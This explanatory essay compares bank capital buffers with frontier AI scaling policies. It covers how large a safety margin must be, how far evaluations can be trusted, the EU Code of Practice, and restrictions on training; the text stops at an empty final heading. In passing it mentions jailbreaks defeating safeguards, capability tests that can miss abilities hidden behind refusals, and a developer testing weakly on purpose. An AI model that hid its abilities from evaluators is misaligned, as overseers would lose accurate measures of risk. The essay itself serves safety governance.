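# Designing safety margins in frontier AI scaling policies that hold under competitive stress

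## Bank capital rules, AI scaling policies and competitive stress

A scaling policy is a published framework in which an AI developer ties the training or release of more capable models to safeguards. Some companies call it a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. The policy names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, and sets out the protections each one requires. Tests are imprecise and protections take time to build, so a careful developer acts before its model reaches a dangerous ability. The safety margin is the distance the developer deliberately keeps between a model's measured abilities and the point at which existing safeguards would no longer suffice.

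Keeping a safety margin takes time and money, and a developer's rivals may choose not to keep one. Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for half a century. They require banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money so that a bad year does not ruin depositors, and they have rewritten the rules more than once after finding that banks had too little of it. Their experience is a useful precedent for AI, but it has important limits.

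### How a bank's own funds absorb a loss

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, most of them loans. It has borrowed 92 from depositors and other lenders, and the remaining 8, its capital, belongs to its shareholders. Some of the bank's borrowers then default on their loans.

| | At the start | After a loss of 5 | After a second loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Owed to depositors and other lenders | 92 | 92 | 92 |
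| Own funds | 8 | 3 | −2 |

Shareholders absorb all of the first loss, so depositors are still safe. In *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by three staff of the international committee that writes bank capital standards, Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025) stress that shareholders' equity absorbs losses instantly, without managers or supervisors having to decide when or whether it should. After the second loss, the bank owes more than it owns. Depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw early, because latecomers may not get all their money back, and a bank run begins.

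Supervisors watch the capital ratio, which is own funds divided by assets, usually weighted by risk. If every asset in the example counts at full weight, the ratio starts at 8%, exactly the international minimum for total capital. A firm that falls below a minimum loses permission to carry on as before. The first loss takes the ratio to about 3.2%, far below the minimum, though the bank can still pay everyone it owes. The minimum is therefore high enough for a supervisor to step in before the bank fails. A buffer is a further required band above the minimum. A bank may let its ratio fall into this band, but it then faces restrictions, for example on dividends.

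Risk weights change how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. In an example from Esho and colleagues, a home loan of 100 Swiss francs with a risk weight of 30% counts as only 30 francs of assets, so at 8% it needs 2.4 francs of capital. The leverage ratio, a cruder rule that ignores risk, requires 3% of the full amount, or 3 francs, so it is the stricter rule in this case.

A bank may want less capital than is safe because thin capital raises its shareholders' return in good years and shifts more of the loss to other people in disastrous ones. Suppose a second bank has the same assets of 100 as the bank above, but own funds of 4 instead of 8. In a good year each makes a profit of 2 (ignoring the interest on the second bank's extra debt), so the first bank's shareholders earn 25% on their money and the second's earn 50%. In a disastrous year each loses 12. Shareholders cannot lose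 more than they put in, so the first bank's shareholders lose 8 and other people bear 4, while the second's lose 4 and other people bear 8.

Lenders would normally charge a bank with little capital more to borrow. Deposit insurance and central bank support weaken that discipline, and Esho and colleagues say the temptation to exploit these safety nets is one reason governments regulate banks. The losses to outsiders can be very large. One estimate they cite puts the median output loss from a systemic banking crisis in a high-income country at around 35% of a year's GDP, accumulated over three years.

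The common international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which agree to apply its standards to their internationally active banks. Basel I, in 1988, set the minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, partly to stop differences between national rules from giving some countries' banks a competitive advantage. Basel II, in 2004, tied capital more closely to measured risk and added supervisory review and public disclosure. It also let banks calculate their risk with their own models if supervisors approved. Basel III, which the Committee issued in 2010 after the financial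 crisis and completed in 2017, raised the amount and quality of capital banks must hold, added buffers above the minimum, and limited how far a bank's own models could lower its requirement.

### The four steps of a scaling policy

A scaling policy starts from a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

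The developer then tests the model, often with outside experts, to find out whether it has the ability in question. Often the developer can't confirm that it does. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. A developer in that position has to act without knowing whether the model has the ability.

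The policy then attaches a required safeguard to the threshold. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Similar protections must meet a higher standard where the threat comes from well-funded teams instead of individuals.

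Last, someone decides whether to proceed or wait. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, based on a written risk report. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Unlike a bank's own funds, which absorb losses even if nobody is paying attention, a scaling policy protects people only when someone with authority chooses to hold a model back.

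METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers. Three of their policies matter most here:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. It is the fifth version of that year; the first of the five, in February, gave up the company's earlier promise to meet its safety standards whatever competitors did.
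- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025, and the company was still applying it in August 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches the relevant threshold, which amounts to keeping a safety margin, though the company does not use the term.

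### Competitive stress

Competitive stress is a period in which rivals' progress puts a firm at a much greater disadvantage if it keeps its safety margin. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports, for example, that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No security incident had forced the delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

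A developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival gives up almost half its lead by waiting six weeks, while a developer that is a year ahead gives up little more than a tenth. The delay allows the same amount of security work in both cases, and the developers' models could be identical, but the share of the lead lost depends on how close the nearest rival is.

The temptation resembles the one in the banking example. A developer that skips the wait keeps its customers and its lead, while the harm from a misused model falls mostly on people outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called that race "very real" but described an opposing incentive: job candidates choose an employer for its responsible practices,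 and the companies they turned down then take an interest in those practices. The evidence is the experience of one executive with an obvious interest in the story. The effect may well hold for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is harder to say whether it holds for a delay that gives up half a developer's lead.

Anthropic argues in its policy that waiting can also do harm. If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but any firm that would rather not wait can use it too, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the firm is sincere.

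Competitive stress looks more like a banking boom than the slump that follows it. In banking, "stress" usually suggests the slump, when losses reduce capital. During the boom, nothing has gone wrong yet, business is growing fast, and each firm sees others profiting from risks it has declined to take.

### Which parts correspond

Most parts of bank capital rules have a rough counterpart in AI scaling policies, although a bank's capital ratio falls towards a minimum while a model's capability rises towards a threshold.

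| Bank regulation | Scaling policy |
|---|---|
| Losses, which use up own funds | Growth in dangerous capability, which uses up the safety margin |
| Own funds | Safeguards already in place |
| Capital ratio | Results of evaluations |
| Minimum | Capability threshold, which a model may not pass without the required safeguard |
| Buffer: a required band above the minimum | A required band short of the threshold |
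| Management buffer: further distance a bank keeps by choice | Safeguards applied early, or a delay nobody required |
| Countercyclical requirement: a buffer that authorities raise while risk is building up and release when it materialises | A margin that would widen during a race |
| Bank supervisor | Mostly the developer's own officers and board |

### Where the comparison fails

AI has no agreed unit of risk, whereas the bank's loss of 5 and its own funds of 8 are both sums of money, so anyone can subtract one from the other. Banking's measurements are less reliable than this example suggests. Esho and colleagues report that much of the gap between the risk weights banks calculate for themselves and the standard ones is unrelated to how risky the assets are, and that many people stopped believing the published ratios at the height of the financial crisis. But when a loan goes bad, the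 loss is in francs or dollars, and it eventually reveals the error.

Nobody can subtract a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) from a classifier in this way. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its most numerical threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model passes it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. These numbers measure the speed of research, not the harm that might follow. Even estimating how far away a threshold is has proved difficult. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer expressed as a sixfold scale-up of the model, but in an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) conceded that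 its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer.

Bank regulators also have a long record of disasters to learn from. Esho and colleagues count over 150 systemic banking crises since 1970. Even so, the studies they review put the best capital ratio anywhere from about 10% to about 20%, using somewhat different definitions of capital, and Esho and colleagues call setting requirements as much art as science. AI developers have far less evidence. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and no one has traced an event of that size to an AI model. Developers therefore have to set thresholds using experts' reasoning about how an attack or a loss of control might unfold, and they have no frequency of past failures to check that reasoning against.

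Finally, no AI supervisor has a bank supervisor's powers. A bank supervisor can impose extra capital on a single bank and can refuse to let it use its own risk models. Supervisors may not use these powers, however, and Esho and colleagues think their more serious recent weakness has been failing to act on problems, more than failing to spot them. California, New York and the European Union have all built rules on scaling policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. But companies still largely decide for themselves whether a model's safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind for this, though it considers the company's framework otherwise improved. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access like that of employees, but it did so voluntarily. Its policy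 recommends going further and having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

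## What a safety margin is and how large it must be

A safety margin is the gap between a model's capabilities when the developer last measured them and the level at which existing safeguards would no longer suffice. It can shrink because more training makes the model more capable, or because a newly discovered jailbreak weakens the safeguards on an unchanged model.

Developers that have quantified this distance have measured it in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train if training techniques had not improved. If a new model uses three times as much compute as the last one, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute has grown ninefold. A margin of 6× means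 effective compute would have to grow sixfold before the safeguards fell short.

A capability threshold marks only the far end of a safety margin, so two developers with the same threshold can have different margins if one keeps its models well short of it and the other trains right up to it. Safeguards can move the far end, because once a developer has installed everything one threshold requires, its margin runs to the next threshold. Installing safeguards is also the main way to rebuild a margin. A bank can rebuild its capital by selling new shares, but a developer can't easily make a trained model less capable, so it has to improve the safeguards or keep the model out of use.

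### Why a reserve of money is something else

One proposal copies bank rules more directly: AI companies would hold money in reserve in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. On the proposal's illustrative scale, the reserve starts at 1–3% of revenue from tokens (the pieces of text that customers pay for) for a narrow model with formally verified outputs, and rises to 20–35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning no one can verify.

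Unlike a lawsuit, such a reserve would take effect before any harm occurred, giving companies a financial reason to build models that others can check. But a company could pay the full reserve and still train a model past a threshold. The reserve would also be too small to cover a catastrophe. A company with $10 billion a year in token revenue would set aside $3.5 billion at the 35% rate, while the catastrophes that Anthropic had in mind in 2023 involved thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safety margin is instead meant to give the developer time to notice a dangerous ability and act on it.

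### What the margin has to cover

Developers evaluate models only occasionally, and models improve between evaluations. The safety margin therefore has to be at least as large as the progress a developer expects before the next evaluation.

After a worrying result, the developer needs time to confirm it, decide what to do, and then either install safeguards or stop. If the developer halts training at once, the model barely changes while engineers work, but if training continues, the margin must cover the progress made in all the months the safeguards take to build. A developer that is unwilling to stop therefore needs a larger margin, and competitive stress gives developers more to lose by stopping. Even after training halts, people get more out of a model already in use because they keep finding better tools and techniques.

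Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that no one could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of a dangerous skill by refusing, but someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. To deal with part of this problem, Anthropic defined its threshold to include abilities that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

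The allowance for missed ability can differ between thresholds. Google DeepMind says in its current framework that it must evaluate conservatively because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. Any such allowance assumes that the developer wants to find the ability, and no fixed allowance will be enough if the developer tests weakly on purpose.

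Finally, the margin must cover ordinary measurement error. A model's score varies with the choice of tasks and from one attempt to the next, and nobody knows exactly how much effective compute a dangerous ability requires. These errors can go in either direction, but only underestimates of the danger use up the margin.

### A rule for the size

A simple rule can combine these four needs. It is an illustration and does not come from any company's policy:

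**margin ≥ G^(Te + Tr) × E × U**

- G is the yearly growth in effective compute.
- Te is the time between evaluations, in years.
- Tr is the time the developer needs to respond, in years.
- E is the allowance for ability that testing missed. It equals 1 if the tests missed nothing.
- U is the allowance for measurement error. It equals 1 if there is none.

The time terms are in the exponent because growth compounds. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it grows about threefold in the first half and threefold again in the second. E and U multiply the result because they act like progress that has already happened unnoticed. If a model is as capable as one with twice its apparent effective compute, the developer has only half the multiple it thought it had.

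For G, we can use an example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which explains what Anthropic would count as a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In the example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. These figures illustrate the definition and are not measurements of Anthropic's own progress.

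Suppose a developer evaluates its models every six months, needs three months to respond, and has perfect tests. It needs a margin of 9^0.75, or about 5.2×, at the slower rate and 27× at the faster rate.

| | G = 9 | G = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin needed with perfect tests | 5.2× | 27× |
| Margin needed if E × U = 3 | 15.6× | 81× |
| Margin needed with perfect tests every three months | 3× | 9× |
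| How long a fixed 6× margin lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The last row is the logarithm of the margin divided by the logarithm of G, in years. At the slower rate, a 6× margin lasts slightly longer than the nine months this developer needs. At the faster rate, it runs out before the next scheduled evaluation, so a developer that keeps the same margin while progress speeds up loses its protection.

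More frequent testing reduces the required margin, but even a developer that tested continuously would need a margin of 3× at the faster rate, because three months of response time would remain. Allowing for imperfect testing with an E × U of 3 increases the required margin as much as half a year of progress at the slower rate. The true value of E × U could be higher or lower, since developers have published little that would settle it.

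The rule also treats growth as smooth, although companies train models in large steps. For example, a company might train a new model from scratch over 90 days, using compute at a steady rate, and finish with nine times the effective compute of its predecessor. The new model would match its predecessor's effective compute on day 10 and reach six times that amount on day 60. It would use up a 6× margin in 50 days, while the same margin would last almost ten months at the average yearly growth rate.

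Anthropic warned in 2023 that ability might not rise in line with compute in the middle of a training run, and that a half-trained model would not yet have had all its fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model for use). A dangerous ability might therefore appear after day 60, perhaps only when the company finishes the model. There is still a strong case for testing during training, and for timing tests by compute as well as by the calendar.

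### The margins that developers wrote down

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still 6× short of the real threshold, a distance it called a buffer.

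The worst case for this scheme is a model that only just avoids setting off the warning. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5×, before the threshold. If effective compute grows 9× a year, that is about 2.2 months of progress. In the 90-day training run described above, it is the 20 days between day 40 and day 60. Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could safely continue while it ran the evaluations. If they confirmed that the model was close and the next set of security measures was not ready, the company would pause training. The margin is large enough for a company that does pause, but it leaves very little room for one that would rather build its safeguards while training continues.

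Google DeepMind announced its own framework on May 17, 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company planned "early warning evaluations" to show when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (by its rough estimate, a model 2 to 2.5 times as large) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off the warning before it was within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the threshold.

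Here the interval between tests was the same size as the guaranteed distance to the threshold. A model that only just avoided the warning could therefore grow sixfold before the next test and arrive exactly at the threshold, leaving no margin for the company's response. In practice the tests might have given earlier warnings than the company promised, and it described its intervals as aims. But the published numbers allowed only for progress between evaluations.

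On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced its 6× buffer with a requirement for a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the test results. Anthropic said that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer. It kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

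In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected to the looser schedule, under which the company would only "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. The critic wanted a firm commitment to one at least every six months. A reply argued that the policy already contained that commitment. For a developer that tests by the calendar, if the interval slips from six months to nine and growth is ninefold a year, the necessary margin rises from 5.2× to 9×.

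Neither company now relies on a fixed multiple as it once did. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for certain more capable models in between. For its threshold on automated research, it says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements. These would act as a safety margin. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if large gains in ability could undermine the earlier case for safety. It may test more often, or move the point that triggers a warning, if faster progress makes its buffer inadequate.

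The change probably improved the tests, but it also removed a figure that Anthropic's staff and board could have compared with events. The public would have struggled to make that comparison, because Anthropic treats details such as a model's size and cost as confidential.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

While the companies were moving away from numbers, the European Union made a safety margin part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in an unofficial copy, a company that signs the Code agrees to define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also include a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable.

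The Code sets no numerical margin, but requires one that is "appropriate" to the risk and allows for three sources of uncertainty. The first is change in the risk itself, such as gains in ability after the assessment, which G, Te and Tr cover in the rule above. The second is weakness in the assessment, including ability that the tests failed to draw out and the accuracy of similar past assessments, which E and U cover. The third is the possibility that people will circumvent or disable the safeguards. The rule has no term for this, because nobody knows how to express a jailbreak as a multiple of compute. A developer could account for it by working out where its safeguards would fall short if one layer had already failed, and measuring the margin to that point instead.

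Other measures make the margin part of a company's decisions. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and it must act in advance if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Measure 7.2 requires it to send the EU's AI Office the details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. Measure 1.1 adds estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. Together, these would give the AI Office much of what it needs to check a rule for sizing margins. The public will see less, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

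The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every provider of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show that a company has done so. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirement. The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

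The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it has begun to use its formal powers. Mätzler dates its first formal requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A signatory with no safety margin would break a voluntary commitment and weaken its evidence that it meets a binding duty, but it would not breach a size requirement, because none exists.

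This leaves companies a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have wide discretion in evaluating and documenting biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make their evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that companies can make choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The size of a safety margin is also a choice of this kind, and one company could call 2× appropriate and another 20× while both cite Measure 4.1.

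### Whether any number can be justified

Anthropic's reason for dropping its buffer applies to any numerical buffer. To design a test that gives a warning when a model is 6× short of a threshold, a developer has to know how a model at that distance would score. If an ability emerges suddenly, a model could look harmless at 2× short and be dangerous soon afterwards. A precise figure might then reassure people who would otherwise have checked more carefully. Anthropic also found that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold.

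These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, but a developer still has to rely on one. If it keeps training for six months before it tests again, it assumes that the model is at least six months short of the threshold. Anthropic has replaced the buffer with a case that models are "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which rests on the same assumption without a definition of "sufficiently".

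The objection is also strongest for E and U, which nobody can measure well. A developer knows how often it tests, how long its last safeguards took to build, and roughly how fast its models are improving. Since E and U can't be less than 1, these facts alone give a lower limit on the margin. For the developer in the example above, it is 5.2× at the slower rate. This limit assumes that danger rises roughly in line with effective compute. If a new technique can produce an ability while hardly changing effective compute, a developer needs to test for that ability directly, and a larger multiple would be a poor substitute.

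Bank supervisors had much better evidence for their numbers. When the Basel Committee calibrated its new ratios in 2010, it looked at banks' losses in bad years, relative to their risk-weighted assets, and paid most attention to the extreme cases. The minimum had to be high enough for creditors to still consider a bank viable after a very large loss. The buffer had to cover a bank's possible losses in a severe downturn, so that the bank stayed above the minimum. The Committee set the minimum at 4.5% in common equity, the part of a bank's own funds that absorbs losses most reliably, and the buffer at 2.5%.

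Setting these figures required judgement as well as data. Someone had to decide how extreme a loss a bank should survive, and the governments and central banks involved had to agree on the result. Basel II had already relied on extrapolation. Its formula for banks that modelled their own credit risk was meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. No bank has a thousand years of loan records, so the formula depended on an assumption about how the rarest losses were distributed.

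AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, but they would need one mainly to decide where a threshold should be. The size of the margin depends on how wrong a developer's forecasts tend to be and how slowly it responds, and developers can keep records of both. Each round of evaluations implies a forecast that the model will not reach the threshold before the next round. Afterwards the developer can check how far the model moved toward the threshold, how long the safeguards took to put in place, and how much more ability testers later found in the same model. Google DeepMind laid some of the groundwork in 2024, when it described its researchers' techniques for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

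Such a record would at first be too short to prove much. If future rounds resemble past ones, the chance that the next error will be larger than all of the previous *n* is 1 in *n* + 1. After nine rounds, a margin large enough for the worst error so far would still have a one-in-ten chance of being too small in the next. To reduce that chance to one in a hundred, a developer would need 99 rounds, or about fifty years at two rounds a year. The twelve developers that METR lists could reach 99 rounds in a little over four years if they pooled their results. The Code of Practice already lets companies use joint estimates when they forecast how soon their models will reach a higher tier.

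Pooling would work less well than this calculation suggests. The companies use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake at once, and a sudden acceleration would make older results a poor guide. Banks face the same difficulty when their records come mostly from calm years. The worst error on record is therefore a starting point, and a developer should add to it if its models are improving faster than they were when it compiled the record.

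Without loss data, a developer can honestly state its safety margin only as a range, with a date by which the margin could run out. Suppose a developer tests a model on June 1 and concludes that it is between 6× and 20× short of a threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that growth could use up a 6× margin by late March of the following year and a 20× margin by that October. The developer should plan for March, so if its safeguards take three months to install, it has to start by late December, even if no new test has shown a warning sign by then. It should also publish the growth rate it assumed and say what evidence would make it bring the date forward.

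Sometimes the lower end of the range will be 1×, meaning that the model may already have reached the threshold. The developer then can't claim any margin and should act as though the model has reached it. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

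## What should happen when a firm enters its margin

Even a developer with a well-sized safety margin will sometimes find that a model is closer to a capability threshold than it expected. If the policy requires action only at the threshold, the developer need not do anything until the model reaches it, and then has to stop everything at once. Bank supervisors had a similar problem with a single minimum capital requirement, and in Basel III they set a second, higher level above it.

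### Why banks have two lines

A bank that holds only the minimum common equity, 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, can't absorb a loss without breaking the rule. After a bad year it would have to cut its lending or sell new shares when few people want to buy them. The capital conservation buffer adds a further 2.5%, so the bank can take some losses and stay above the minimum, but the restrictions begin when its equity falls below 7%.

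Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a bank inside the buffer carries on lending and trading as normal. The rules limit only dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The less capital the bank has left, the more of its earnings it must keep.

| Common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% |
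| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000, common equity of 80, and enough other capital to meet the other minimums. It loses 27, which takes its common equity ratio from 8% to 5.3%. It has no earnings that year, so it can't make a net payout. In each later year it earns 10, its assets stay the same, and it pays out as much as the steps allow. The ratios below leave out the current year's earnings.

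| Year after the loss | Ratio | Earnings kept | Paid out | Common equity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 8 | 2 | 61 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6 | 4 | 67 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 4 | 6 | 71 |
| 4 | 7.1% | 0 | 10 | 71 |

The bank needs three years of reduced payouts to rebuild its buffer. If it wants to pay out 5 in the first year instead of 2, it can raise the other 3 from private investors, which leaves it with the same capital as if it had paid 2.

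The Committee wanted the restrictions near the top of the buffer to be mild, because it expects banks to fall into it from time to time. If entering the buffer cost too much, banks would treat 7% as a new minimum and again have no capital they were willing to use. (Many do seem reluctant to enter it.)

### Dividends during the crisis

The restrictions apply to payouts because of what banks did in 2007–09. As their capital ratios fell, banks cut lending but kept up their dividends and bonuses, according to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). Lloyds TSB, a British bank, paid dividends worth 167% of its losses over the period.

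Acharya, Gujral and colleagues (2020), in *Dividends and Bank Capital in the Financial Crisis of 2007-2009*, tracked the quarterly dividends of 25 large financial firms. Lehman Brothers lost $5.3 billion in the second quarter of 2008 and then raised its dividend from $95 million to $118 million, just before it went bankrupt. Merrill Lynch paid $699 million in the last quarter of 2008, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Some banks did cut their dividends sharply. Wachovia cut its dividend from $808 million to $108 million in one quarter, but by then it was close to failure. Acharya and colleagues also cite an estimate by Eric Rosengren of the Boston Federal Reserve that the largest American banks would have kept nearly $80 billion if they had stopped paying dividends once the strain showed in lending markets. That was close to half of what the government put into the same banks in late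 2008.

Cziraki, Laux and Loranth describe two possible motives. Banks may have wanted to move money to shareholders before creditors or the government had to bear the losses, or they may have feared that investors would read a lower dividend as a sign of trouble. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) put much of the blame on that fear and called it a collective action problem. Each bank had a reason to keep paying while the others paid, although all would have been safer if they had stopped together.

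A rule can remove most of this fear. If every bank with a ratio of 5.3% has to keep 80% of its earnings, investors learn nothing from a low dividend that they didn't already know from the ratio. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, 18 of 21 jurisdictions on the Basel Committee announced restrictions on dividends, so healthy banks were also under pressure to pay out less.

AI developers have a harder version of the problem. A bank that cuts its dividend first may only look weaker than its rivals, but a developer that delays a model first falls behind if the others carry on. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Restrictions written in advance can settle what one developer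 will do, but they can't prevent it from falling behind a rival that has none.

### Gradual and sharp restrictions

Countries have applied the buffer in different ways. Of 13 jurisdictions in the Committee's 2022 survey, eight tighten the limits on payouts gradually and five ban all payouts as soon as a bank falls below its combined buffers. Some also let supervisors add restrictions.

Under a sharp ban, the bank in the example would keep all its earnings for two years. Its ratio would rise from 5.3% to 6.3% and then to 7.3%, so it would leave the buffer a year sooner than under the gradual version. The ban is also easier to check. But a bank that slips from 7.01% to 6.99% would lose its entire dividend, which gives its managers a strong reason to dispute the measurement. The gradual version weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the first step already requires the bank to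 keep 40% of its earnings.

There is little evidence on which design works better. The Basel Committee tested whether markets reacted more strongly to banks nearing their buffers where the restrictions were sharp, and found no statistically significant difference. Its survey found only 26 banks that had entered their buffers since 2017, most of them apparently small. Seventeen of them faced a complete ban on payouts, and six faced no restriction.

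One of the Committee's case studies suggests that a firm's plan for leaving its buffer may matter as much as the restriction. A large bank entered its buffer in early 2017 after loan losses and restructuring costs. It gave its supervisor a plan to raise capital and sell both a subsidiary and its asset management business, and it left the buffer before its next restricted payment fell due.

### What corresponds to a dividend

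Paying a dividend is optional, benefits the bank's owners, and leaves the bank with less capital to absorb the next loss. An AI developer can do something similar in at least three ways.

The developer can start a larger training run, which directly moves its most capable model closer to a threshold. It can also give more of its own staff and automated systems access to a model, or give the model wider permissions. The model's abilities stay the same, but a dangerous ability that the tests missed can then do more damage, and a model that speeds up research also shortens the time to the next threshold. The developer can also release the model. Outsiders then look for jailbreaks and better ways to draw out its abilities, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back.

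OpenAI already separates these decisions to some extent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of its model Astra before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A developer would then have to justify continuing a run rather than let it proceed by default.

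The comparison with dividends is weakest for training. A bank can skip a dividend and still operate normally, but an AI developer's main business is building better models. Restrictions on training will therefore hurt a developer more than payout limits hurt a bank, and the developer's managers will try harder to avoid them. The restrictions can still allow much of its other work, including sales of existing models, work on safeguards, and training runs too small to bring any model closer to the threshold.

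### A ladder for AI developers

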